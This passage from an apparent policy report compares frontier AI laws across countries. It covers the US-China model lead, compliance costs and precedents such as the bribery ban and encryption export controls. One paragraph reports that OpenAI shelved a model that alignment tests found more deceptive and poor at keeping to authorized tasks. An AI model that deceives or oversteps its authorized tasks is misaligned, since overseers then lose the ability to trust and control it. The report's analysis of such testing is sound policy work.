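China could still restrict the release of open-weight models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect a system in which companies release basic models freely, submit frontier models for security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. Such a system would stop a dangerous Chinese model before anyone downloads it, which no American law can do. But Cheung and Wang also argue that openness helps make up for China's shortage of computing power, which gives the government a reason to keep allowing releases. Tech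 Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* finds support for both openness and control in the same speech by Xi Jinping.

### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, is the foreign law that most resembles the American ones. Its safety duties apply to the most advanced AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. Developers must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. Companies must also tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label its output.

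The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000. The government also promised not to impose any fines for at least a year, so none could have tested the law before 2027.

Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect in September 2025. Parliament wrote it mainly to encourage AI research and use. Businesses have a duty to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate cases in which AI violates people's rights and give advice, but the Act contains no fines. A developer can release a frontier model in Japan without telling the government about its dangers.

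The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. In 2024 its government promised to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but those developers still work with the UK's AI Security Institute voluntarily. The institute has some of the best technical staff of any government body that tests frontier models, which shows that a country can know a lot about AI risk without having the power to act on it.

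In January 2026, these governments responded differently when users of X were getting its AI tool, Grok, to produce sexualized images of real people. Japan's Cabinet Office asked the company to improve its safeguards. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. The European Commission opened one under its Digital Services Act, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Britain has strong powers over content on a platform but cannot require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities.

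### Where an American law would be stricter

The table compares the main rules with the state frontier laws:

| | Who is covered | Before release | After release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Report incidents; yearly outside audits in Illinois | $1 million to $3 million per violation |
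| European Union | General-purpose models on the EU market, with the heaviest duties above 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks | Report incidents; give the Commission access on request | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | Pass a security assessment and register | Label output and remove illegal content | Closure of the service; prosecution in some cases |
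| South Korea | AI that affects Korean users, with safety duties at 10^26 operations | Assess and reduce risks | Monitor incidents and label output | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Japan | AI businesses in general | No binding test | Cooperate with government policy | None |
| United Kingdom | No AI statute | Voluntary tests | General laws, such as the Online Safety Act | Depends on the general law |

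The House draft by Obernolte and Trahan would be stricter than the European Act on audits, because the Act sets no schedule for them. The draft would also make companies publish their risk plans, whereas developers in Europe give most of the detail to the Commission. It would be no stricter on risk assessment or incident reports, and its threshold is ten times as high as Europe's. For any company with more than about $12 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is higher than a full year of the draft's daily fines.

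Amodei's outline goes further than European law in two ways. No country in the table has a waiting period like the one he wants or a law designed to block a risky training run. The competitiveness argument is much stronger against those two proposals than against the House draft, because American companies that sell in Europe already have to do most of what the draft requires in some form.

An American law would be stricter than China's rules on catastrophic risk, outside audits and reports about models that escape, but looser on registration, labels and almost everything to do with content. Chinese developers therefore have real compliance costs, though most of those costs come from rules that serve political control. Moonshot and others also release new models quickly, which suggests that registration does not slow them much.

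The House draft would be stricter than South Korean law on audits and fines, and about as strict on who must assess risks. It would be stricter than the Japanese and British rules on nearly every duty.

### The Brussels effect

Foreign rules can also help an American law if companies find it easier to follow one standard everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the *Brussels effect* in 2012, after seeing companies apply European rules on privacy, chemicals and food far outside Europe. For example, a manufacturer that removes a chemical to comply with European rules may stop using it in every country. Governments sometimes copy the rules too, but companies may follow them even where governments have not.

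Bradford gives five conditions under which companies will follow one market's rules worldwide. The market must be large enough that companies won't abandon it. The regulator must have the expertise and powers to enforce its rules, and must be willing to set stricter standards than others. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move, such as consumers. It must also be cheaper or more practical for a company to make one version of its product than several.

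The United States easily meets the first condition for companies that sell access to closed models. It only partly meets it for Chinese laboratories that give weights away, since Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to the laboratories whose models they used. American regulators could acquire the necessary expertise if Congress funded them. US rules would be stricter on audits, while EU rules would be stricter on fines and cover more models, so companies might follow whichever rule was tougher on each point.

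The fourth condition holds for a test required before sale, because American customers stay in the United States. It holds much less well for a limit on research, because new laboratories could avoid the limit by starting abroad. Moving an activity to another jurisdiction to escape stricter rules is called *regulatory arbitrage*.

The last condition is the most interesting for AI because some parts of a model are much easier to vary by country than others. A frontier model is very expensive to train, so a developer that has to secure the model's weights, test whether it helps people make weapons, or train it to refuse requests will probably do so once for all markets. Filters and labels are easier to switch on and off for each country. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that Chinese censorship had blocked, so someone who has the weights can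 change even behavior learned in training.

A company can also withhold a product from a strict market. In 2024 Meta decided not to release a new version of its Llama models that could interpret images in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Withholding a product from the US is harder for a foreign developer because the American market is so large.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung wrote *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* in 2022, before the Act was final. They thought parts of the European rules were likely to have a Brussels effect, especially among large American technology companies. The leading American developers have since signed the European code, which fits that forecast fairly well. But these companies had written their own safety frameworks before the code existed, so it is hard to say how much of their present behavior comes from European law.

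### The case for expecting fragmented rules

By contrast, in *AI Regulation: Competition, Arbitrage and Regulatory Capture*, Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold predict strong pressure toward isolation because the stakes are so high. They draw on the history of competition law, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing. They see governments as competitors that use AI rules, privacy law and intellectual property to promote national interests, while companies try to steer the rules to their own benefit. Companies may move activity elsewhere if a country regulates alone, but they face a patchwork if every country insists on its own rules. Despite the pressure toward isolation, groups of countries with similar interests may harmonize their rules to avoid both problems.

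Much of what happened in 2026 suggests that countries are not converging on one set of AI rules. China drafted export controls on AI while American officials discussed restrictions on Chinese models. China has not approved any American frontier model for public use. Europe postponed part of its own AI law, which it would have had less reason to do if it were confident of setting the world's standard. Neither the United States nor China joined even the modest Paris Call.

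Yet the two predictions mostly concern different rules. Governments disagree deeply about political content, and each wants to control technology with military value, so their rules in those areas will almost certainly differ. They have much less reason to disagree about whether a model should help a stranger make a virus more deadly. The American states, the EU and South Korea already ask developers to assess severe risks, and a developer can use much of the same testing to satisfy all of them. If Congress adopted duties close to the European ones, companies could reuse more of that work, and a foreign developer would find it harder to give up both the American and European markets than either one alone.

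A Chinese lab that publishes its model weights and does not seek Western customers would still be regulated only by China, which has not yet adopted binding rules on dangerous capabilities.

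## What regulation costs developers, and how long a lead lasts

A rule that binds OpenAI but not China's Moonshot reduces the US lead. Estimates of that lead range from about two to ten months, depending on what researchers measure. It is less certain how much a rule would reduce it, but delays would probably account for most of the reduction and paperwork for comparatively little.

### How far ahead American developers are

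Most estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones, which is close to comparing the United States with China because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag as the time between an open-weight model and the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index of benchmark results. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score at the start of September. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

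The figure of 93 days depends partly on the date. A model's score stays the same after release, so the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3 started 95 days behind in July and would have been 194 days behind on November 3, if no other open-weight model had passed it by then. The next day, Moonshot posted the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was only 64 days behind. A politician could therefore have used the same data that week to say that China was two months behind or six.

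Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gets similar results from its own index. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Followers have thus matched each advance within months, but American developers kept making new ones, so for more than two years the followers have not caught up. This complicates Abiri's claim that an American lead would not last.

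The lead is longer in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model in October, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. That is between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so the lag was six to seven months. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts two slightly older Chinese models four to seven months behind and finds that the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's testers at CAISI placed one of those two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind in overall ability.

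British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers also asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. Press coverage has sometimes made the gap look much smaller. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) claimed that Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, pointing to its high rank in tests of front-end coding, the work of building the visible part of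 a website.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these results measure abilities that an ordinary customer might not be able to use. They also tested Kimi K3 on only a few benchmarks. But the difference is large enough to show that front-end coding is a poor guide to the abilities that worry security officials most.

Comparisons with open-weight models can also overstate how far behind China is, because Chinese companies often sell access to a model before they publish its weights. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 12 days before it posted the weights. Raschka's method gives a lag of 52 days if measured from the start of sales. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model scored 55 on another index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. Alibaba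 and ByteDance have never published the weights of some of their strongest models, so estimates based on open weights omit them.

### What the benchmarks miss

Developers can train a model on the questions in a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, and its score then exaggerates its ability. *How far behind are open models?* reports that open models were four to six months behind across nine public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind across eight whose questions are private. Estimates that rely on public benchmarks therefore probably understate the American lead.

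A test of practical work gave similar results. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. According to Mantell and Stewart, closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those. Eleven tasks with one attempt each is a small sample, but the work was unfamiliar to every model.

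None of these comparisons includes private models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with those. The American lead is longer than the comparisons show only if American developers hold their models back longer than Chinese developers do, which outsiders can't check. A rule that delays releases shortens the lead in publicly available models, but the developer can still use its new model for research. A limit on internal use, such as Amodei's waiting period, restricts that research instead of the public release.

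Benchmarks also test one copy of a model at a time, and a country's strength in AI depends on how many copies it can run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. A safety rule would not take away that computing power, so American companies could still serve far more customers and run far more experiments even if Chinese models were equally good.

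A lead in months is a poor measure of how dangerous the follower's models already are. In a controlled test, Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 per version. American models may have been half a year ahead, but that lead would not protect users whose browsers had not yet been updated.

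The gap may change. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will pull ahead in at least one area, where they may be able to train directly on user feedback. It also argues that the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability, since revenue pays for the next round of investment. If so, a rule that caused American developers to lose many customers would do more lasting harm than one that delayed them by a few weeks.

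### What a wait would cost

METR measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment and colleagues find that time horizons are doubling about every 110 days. A developer that stopped all work for *d* days would therefore fall behind one that carried on by a factor of 2^(*d*/110), which is 1.5 for a 60-day stop and 1.8 for a 90-day stop. If the developer that carried on had a model with a 27-hour horizon, about the longest that METR has measured in a public model, the one that stopped for 90 days would have a model with a 15-hour horizon.

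A 90-day stop would thus use up almost all of the 93-day lead that Raschka measures. Three months also makes a bigger difference to capability than it used to. In the years to early 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, so a 93-day lead meant a time horizon less than 1.4 times as long. Opponents of a moratorium are right that even a short one could end the United States' lead.

Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days is much milder than a stop. The company could still sell its new model, and its researchers could still work with the previous one. They would lose only the extra help from the new model.

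METR's assessment of Anthropic, as summarized in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's help with research probably explains most of the increase. For a rough estimate, suppose it explains all of it, so that researchers work twice as fast with the newest model as they would with no AI. If they had to give up AI entirely for 90 days, they would lose 45 days' worth of work.

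But they would still have the previous model. If it made them 1.6 times as fast as they would be without AI, they would work at 80 percent of full speed during the wait and lose 18 days. The 1.6 is a guess, and the true figure would depend on how much better the new model was.

| What the company gives up | Days lost in a 60-day wait | Shortfall in time horizon | Days lost in a 90-day wait | Shortfall in time horizon |
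|---|---|---|---|---|
| All work | 60 | 1.46 times | 90 | 1.76 times |
| All help from AI | 30 | 1.21 times | 45 | 1.33 times |
| Help from the newest model only | 12 | 1.08 times | 18 | 1.12 times |

The last row is closest to Amodei's proposal, but the losses could add up. A company that made three much stronger models in a year, and waited 90 days each time, would lose 54 days, more than half of Raschka's lead. It would lose more time per wait as AI did more of the research, because each new model would then be a greater improvement on the last. At the top of METR's range, a company that gave up all AI help for 90 days would lose 60 days instead of 45.

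A rival that learns from American models through distillation would slow down somewhat if those models improved more slowly, so the lead would shrink by less than the time American developers lost. How much less depends on how heavily Chinese developers rely on distillation, which is still unclear.

Some people who want a much longer slowdown also think the lead is short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States probably needs an international agreement. The figures support that reasoning, because a lead of a few months leaves room for weeks of testing under an American law alone, but if safety requires years, the United States could not slow down for that long under domestic law alone without giving up its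 lead.

### OpenAI's delay in the fall of 2026

Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited at most two months longer than planned for a new flagship.

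During those weeks Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which outscored OpenAI's existing flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on the index that Willison cites. On Epoch's general index, GPT-6 Astra still shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5. The delay may have weakened OpenAI's standing somewhat, but the United States kept the lead on both indexes because Anthropic had a model at or near the top. If a law delayed every American developer at once, the country could not rely on one to keep the lead while another waited, though developers rarely finish their models at the same time.

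The commercial cost is hard to separate from the effects of other events that fall. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, although the company says it is growing rapidly. The missing model may have contributed to any slowdown, but so may competition from Anthropic.

The case shows that a leading developer can delay its best model by several weeks and stay near the frontier. It is weaker evidence about a fixed, mandatory waiting period. OpenAI held back a model that had failed its tests, and releasing it could have damaged the company's reputation. A mandatory period would also delay models that pass, without protecting the developer's reputation.

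### The price of compliance

The state frontier laws mostly require documents, which are cheap for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. In *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute asked several AI models to estimate the work that an early version of New York's RAISE Act would require. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or about one full-time employee. At $200 an hour, that is $214,000 to $562,000. Even the higher figure is about 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold.

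The method is crude because nobody timed a real company doing the work. Still, the estimate would have to be ten times too low for the cost to reach 1 percent of such a company's revenue. California's SB 53 requires much the same documents as the RAISE Act, so its cost should be similar. Companies had also started on much of this work before the laws required it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025.

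Audits would add to the cost of compliance. If a developer paid ten people $400,000 each per year to handle compliance and had two outside audits a year at $2.5 million each, it would spend $9 million a year. That is 1.8 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but less than 0.02 percent for one as large as OpenAI.

The best-known European estimates concern other parts of the AI Act. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, found that setting up a quality management system for high-risk AI would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation used the study to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The CEPS researchers objected that their estimate of added costs applied only to high-risk systems, and in full only to companies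 that had none of the required practices. Neither estimate covers what a frontier developer would pay, because the Commission's original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models.

Delay can cost a large developer far more than any of these expenses. Suppose a new model would raise a company's $50 billion annual revenue by 10 percent. A 45-day review, like the one in Senator Warner's bill, would cost the company about $616 million in delayed sales if none of it overlapped with the company's own testing. That is nearly 70 times the $9 million for staff and audits. To protect competitiveness, Congress should focus more on letting official tests overlap with the company's own than on limiting the number of reports.

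### What privacy law did to European startups

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what companies may do with personal data, provides some of the best evidence that regulation can drive investment away. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. It subtracted the change in US investment after the law took effect in May 2018 from the change in European investment, so that a worldwide rise or fall would not distort the result.

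Relative to the United States, the number of European deals fell by 17.6 percent and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent. These are large effects, but the data cover only about four months after the law took effect, when investors were still unsure how strictly officials would enforce it. Some may only have postponed their deals. The method also can't distinguish money that investors held back from money they moved to American startups, which would count twice, as a European loss and an American gain. A country worried about losing ground to a rival would still be concerned about money moving there.

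Later research suggests that the GDPR had lasting effects on how companies used data. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared European and American customers of a large cloud provider. Two years after the law took effect, European firms stored 26 percent less data than comparable American firms and did 15 percent less computing. The researchers calculate that the law raised the cost of data by about 20 percent on average.

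The GDPR differs from a frontier AI law in two ways. It applies to almost every business that handles personal data, including tiny startups, while the state frontier laws place their main duties on a few very large companies. It also limits the use of data, an essential input, whereas a duty to publish a safety plan leaves a developer with all its data and chips. A limit on using AI to build better AI is more like the GDPR, because AI is becoming an essential input to AI research. The privacy studies are therefore a good reason to worry about Amodei's waiting period, but much weaker evidence about the House bill.

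### Whether regulation can pay for itself

Research on environmental rules is more encouraging. Porter and van der Linde argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995) that well-designed rules push companies to find improvements that recover some or all of the cost of complying. For example, a factory that has to cut its waste may discover it was throwing away useful material. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. The weak version is only that regulation stimulates some innovation, while the strong version is that it makes the regulated companies more competitive than before.

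*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017), a review of the evidence, found that countries that lead with strict rules can suffer small short-run losses in trade, jobs and productivity, mainly in industries that use a lot of energy or pollute heavily. Other factors, such as transport costs and the quality of local workers, have much more influence on where companies do business. The evidence supports the weak Porter hypothesis, that environmental rules lead to more innovation in clean technology, but does not seem to support the strong version, that the benefits of this innovation outweigh the costs for the companies that have to comply.

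The finding that losses are small applies only partly to AI. Cement is expensive to ship, which protects a regulated cement maker from distant competitors, but a US customer can switch to a Chinese AI model in minutes. The effect of delay is an even greater difference. Steel sells about as well a year later, but an AI model released a year late has lost most of its value.

At least one piece of AI safety research has proved profitable. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, partly to make AI systems follow human intentions. It later helped turn text predictors into useful assistants such as ChatGPT. But the companies did this work without a law requiring it, so the example doesn't show that Congress has to require safety research.

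### Why Europe fell behind

Opponents of American rules often point to Europe, which regulates technology strictly and has few leading AI companies. Anu Bradford disputes this explanation in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She gives four other reasons for Europe's weakness:

- European companies face different languages, laws and business practices in each country, so a startup can't easily grow across the continent.
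- Europe's capital markets are small and divided, and startups have trouble raising large sums.
- Harsh bankruptcy laws and a culture that punishes failure discourage founders from taking risks.
- The United States has been much better at attracting talented immigrants.

The timing supports her argument. American companies such as Google, Amazon and Facebook dominated the internet long before the GDPR took effect in 2018. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025, so they cannot explain why OpenAI started in San Francisco rather than Paris.

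The privacy studies suggest that regulation added to Europe's difficulties, and Bradford's argument doesn't show that it is harmless. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, blamed regulation as well as weak capital markets and a fragmented market in his report for the European Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024). He counted about 100 laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Some of the fragmentation is regulatory, because national authorities enforce European rules differently.

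Bradford's reasons are mostly reassuring for the United States, because it has deep capital markets and one large national market, and a federal AI law would not change either. Fragmentation is the most relevant to Congress, since diverging state laws could cause American companies some of the same trouble.

### Whether small firms pay more

Fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) examined about 4 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that websites soon used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers and that the market among those suppliers became 17 percent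 more concentrated. Google gained share at the expense of smaller firms. These findings are some evidence for David Sacks's warning that regulation can favor large companies.

The GDPR, however, has few exemptions for small firms. A startup with $20 million in revenue would spend 45 percent of that revenue on compliance if it needed the $9 million budget above. Under the revenue thresholds in the state frontier laws and the House draft, the same startup would have few or no obligations, unless customizing someone else's model made it a frontier developer.

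Some companies will also stay small to avoid crossing a regulatory threshold. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studied France, where many labor rules begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Firms just below that size were less likely to innovate when demand for their products grew, since growing would bring them under the rules. The paper estimates that this reduces innovation in the French economy by about 5 percent. The effect should be smaller for a threshold of $500 million in revenue, because few founders would turn down the chance to build a leading AI company to save $9 million a year.

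Thresholds that exempt small firms from regulation don't protect them from delays in getting better models. A startup that builds its product on Claude or GPT gets each new version only once the developer is allowed to release it. If a federal review delayed the American model by six weeks, the startup might switch to Kimi, a Chinese model, in the meantime.

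## Earlier cases in which the United States regulated first

In 1977 Congress banned American companies from bribing foreign officials, when German companies could still deduct such bribes from their taxes. The argument that followed was much like the current one over AI, and economists have had time to measure some of the law's effects. Three other American rules were also stricter than what most countries enforced. One limited exports of encryption software, one threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges, and one restricts airlines from countries with weak aviation regulators. The encryption limits failed, and the other rules took very different amounts of time to work.

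### The ban on foreign bribery

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) grew out of Watergate. Investigators looking for illegal campaign donations found secret corporate funds that also paid for bribes abroad. More than 450 companies admitted to questionable or illegal payments totaling over $300 million, according to *Impact of Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on U.S. Business* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Act forbids American companies, and foreign companies listed on American exchanges, to give foreign officials anything of value to win business. Listed companies must also keep accurate books, which makes secret funds harder to hide.

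Business groups complained that foreign rivals would pay the bribes and take the contracts. To test this, the GAO sent questionnaires to 250 of the 1,000 largest industrial companies. More than 30 percent of the respondents with foreign business said they had lost some of it because of the Act, but most reported little or no effect. Losses were more common among the largest companies. In a separate survey of aircraft and construction firms, which often sell to governments, 54 percent of the 28 respondents said the Act had hurt their business abroad.

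Companies that dislike a law have a reason to blame it for lost sales, so these figures may be too high. American exports rose after the Act passed, although a Commerce Department official attributed the increase to the weak dollar and thought exports would have risen faster without the Act.

Economists who looked at trade and investment data also disagreed. *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (Graham, 1984) compared America's market share in countries where the Act was supposed to be a serious obstacle with its share elsewhere, and found no difference. *Forbidden Payment* (Hines, 1995) found that four measures of American business activity fell sharply in bribe-prone countries after 1977. Graham's test covered American industry as a whole, so it may have missed losses in the few industries that depend on foreign governments.

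Hines also found that the Act did not significantly reduce the role of bribery in international business. If so, American companies lost contracts because of the ban while foreign officials kept collecting bribes from others. Opponents of a federal AI law predict the same outcome, and Hines's finding is their best historical evidence.

The government limited the damage by rarely enforcing the law. Brewster (2017), in *Enforcing the FCPA*, counts 40 cases between 1977 and 1996, and even the ten largest had average fines of under $10 million. She argues that officials held back deliberately to keep the support of American business. But companies could not rely on lax enforcement. About 90 percent of the GAO's respondents had written codes of conduct, nearly all of which covered improper foreign payments. A law can therefore put careful companies at a disadvantage even when officials seldom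 enforce it.

### Twenty years to a treaty

Other countries were slower to follow than some senators had expected. A proposal at the United Nations failed in the 1970s because of Cold War politics and a dispute over payments to South Africa's apartheid government, and other countries refused to discuss bribery in trade talks. In 1988 Congress amended the Act and told the executive branch to seek an agreement through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its members did not agree to recommend ending tax deductions for bribes until 1996. They signed a binding Anti-Bribery Convention in December 1997.

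The American law helped bring this about by giving companies such as General Electric, which had to obey it anyway, a reason to lobby for a treaty that would bind their rivals. But Brewster also credits new research on how corruption harms poor countries, a change of policy at the World Bank and a series of bribery scandals in Europe. Without those, the United States might have waited much longer for a treaty.

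Enforcement grew greatly after the treaty. Brewster counts 428 cases from 1997 to 2016, and the ten largest fines averaged $484 million. Seven of those ten were against foreign companies, including a record $800 million for Germany's Siemens. American prosecutors had long been able to charge foreign companies listed in New York, but the treaty made other governments more willing to accept such cases and hand over evidence.

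The treaty was probably necessary for the surge in prosecutions, but it was not the only cause. Christensen, Maffett and Rauter (2020), in *Policeman for the World*, count just 53 successful prosecutions up to 2004 and date the surge to about 2005, seven years after the treaty. They also point to closer international cooperation after the September 11, 2001, attacks and to stricter American accounting rules.

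Christensen and colleagues found that investment from OECD countries in countries with a high risk of corruption fell by about 2.9 percent on average, relative to the investing countries' GDP. It fell by at least as much for foreign companies as for American ones. Companies from some countries outside the OECD took up part of the business, but not enough to offset the decline. Once the law reached most competitors, it therefore no longer put American companies at a special disadvantage. In a survey reported by Corporate Compliance Insights, the share of American companies that said they had lost business to corrupt competitors fell from 44 percent in 2006 to 24 percent in 2015.

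Other governments did not have to enforce the ban vigorously for this to happen. According to *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements*, most of them cooperated with American prosecutors without becoming strong enforcers themselves. An AI agreement might work similarly. If China let outside evaluators test its frontier models, Americans would benefit even if Chinese regulators rarely punished anyone. But the bribery cases are not very encouraging about China, which has not ratified the convention. Christensen and colleagues find that American enforcement essentially reached only companies based in countries that had ratified it, and those companies were mostly from allies of the United States.

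### The 2025 pause

President Trump revived the competitiveness argument 27 years after the treaty. In *Executive Order 14209* (2025), he complained that officials had stretched the Act "beyond proper bounds" and ordered the Justice Department to stop opening cases for 180 days, with individual exceptions. The White House justified the order in a fact sheet by saying that national security depends on American companies gaining commercial advantages around the world.

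The Department of Justice's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025), which followed in June, continued enforcement of the law but told prosecutors to give priority to bribes that help drug cartels, threaten national security or deprive identifiable American companies of business, and to leave routine business practices alone. According to a footnote, the most significant cases so far had been overwhelmingly against foreign companies. This record weakens the argument that the Act mainly handicaps Americans, and it helps to explain why the administration kept it.

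Enforcement still fell. The Justice Department brought seven cases in 2025, only two of them against companies. Even including one case that it declined to prosecute in return for the profits from the bribery, the total was the lowest since WilmerHale began counting in 2010 (*FCPA Year-in-Review*, 2026). But enforcement did not stop altogether. The department lifted the pause the day after it issued the guidelines (Miller & Chevalier, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports a new guilty plea over bribes for aircraft maintenance contracts in Latin America, though that investigation is more than a decade old. In November 2026 the department brought its first case under a newer companion law, which punishes foreign officials who demand bribes (WilmerHale, *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention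 Act*, 2026).

The treaty has also made the ban somewhat less dependent on the United States. Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe’s Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees signs that European governments are committed to upholding the rules even without American involvement.

### Limits on exporting encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the US government classified encryption tools as munitions and limited the length of the keys in exported products, partly so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. A common limit was 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys, and each extra bit doubles that number. In 1995 a researcher in France used about 120 computers for eight days to find the 40-bit key that protected a message from the exported version of Netscape's web browser.

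American companies could sell strong encryption at home, but abroad they had to offer weaker versions or stay out of the market. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* recounts that by the mid-1990s experts projected billions of dollars in losses. Although these were forecasts, the companies' complaint was credible because foreign customers could buy elsewhere. One industry-sponsored count in 1999 found 805 competing products made in 35 other countries.

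Free software was even harder to control. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years, then dropped the case without charges. Supporters later printed PGP's source code in books, which the export rules did not restrict, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers. According to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, the controls were increasingly unable to stop encryption from spreading even in the early 1990s.

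The government relaxed its encryption export controls in stages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, it first eased the rules for banks and for products with "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain a user's key. In 1998 it relaxed the limits on 56-bit products and on stronger ones for certain buyers. New regulations in January 2000 allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review. The Register (2000) reported that most other countries with similar controls had also relaxed them or stopped enforcing them, and that attempts at a universal agreement had failed.

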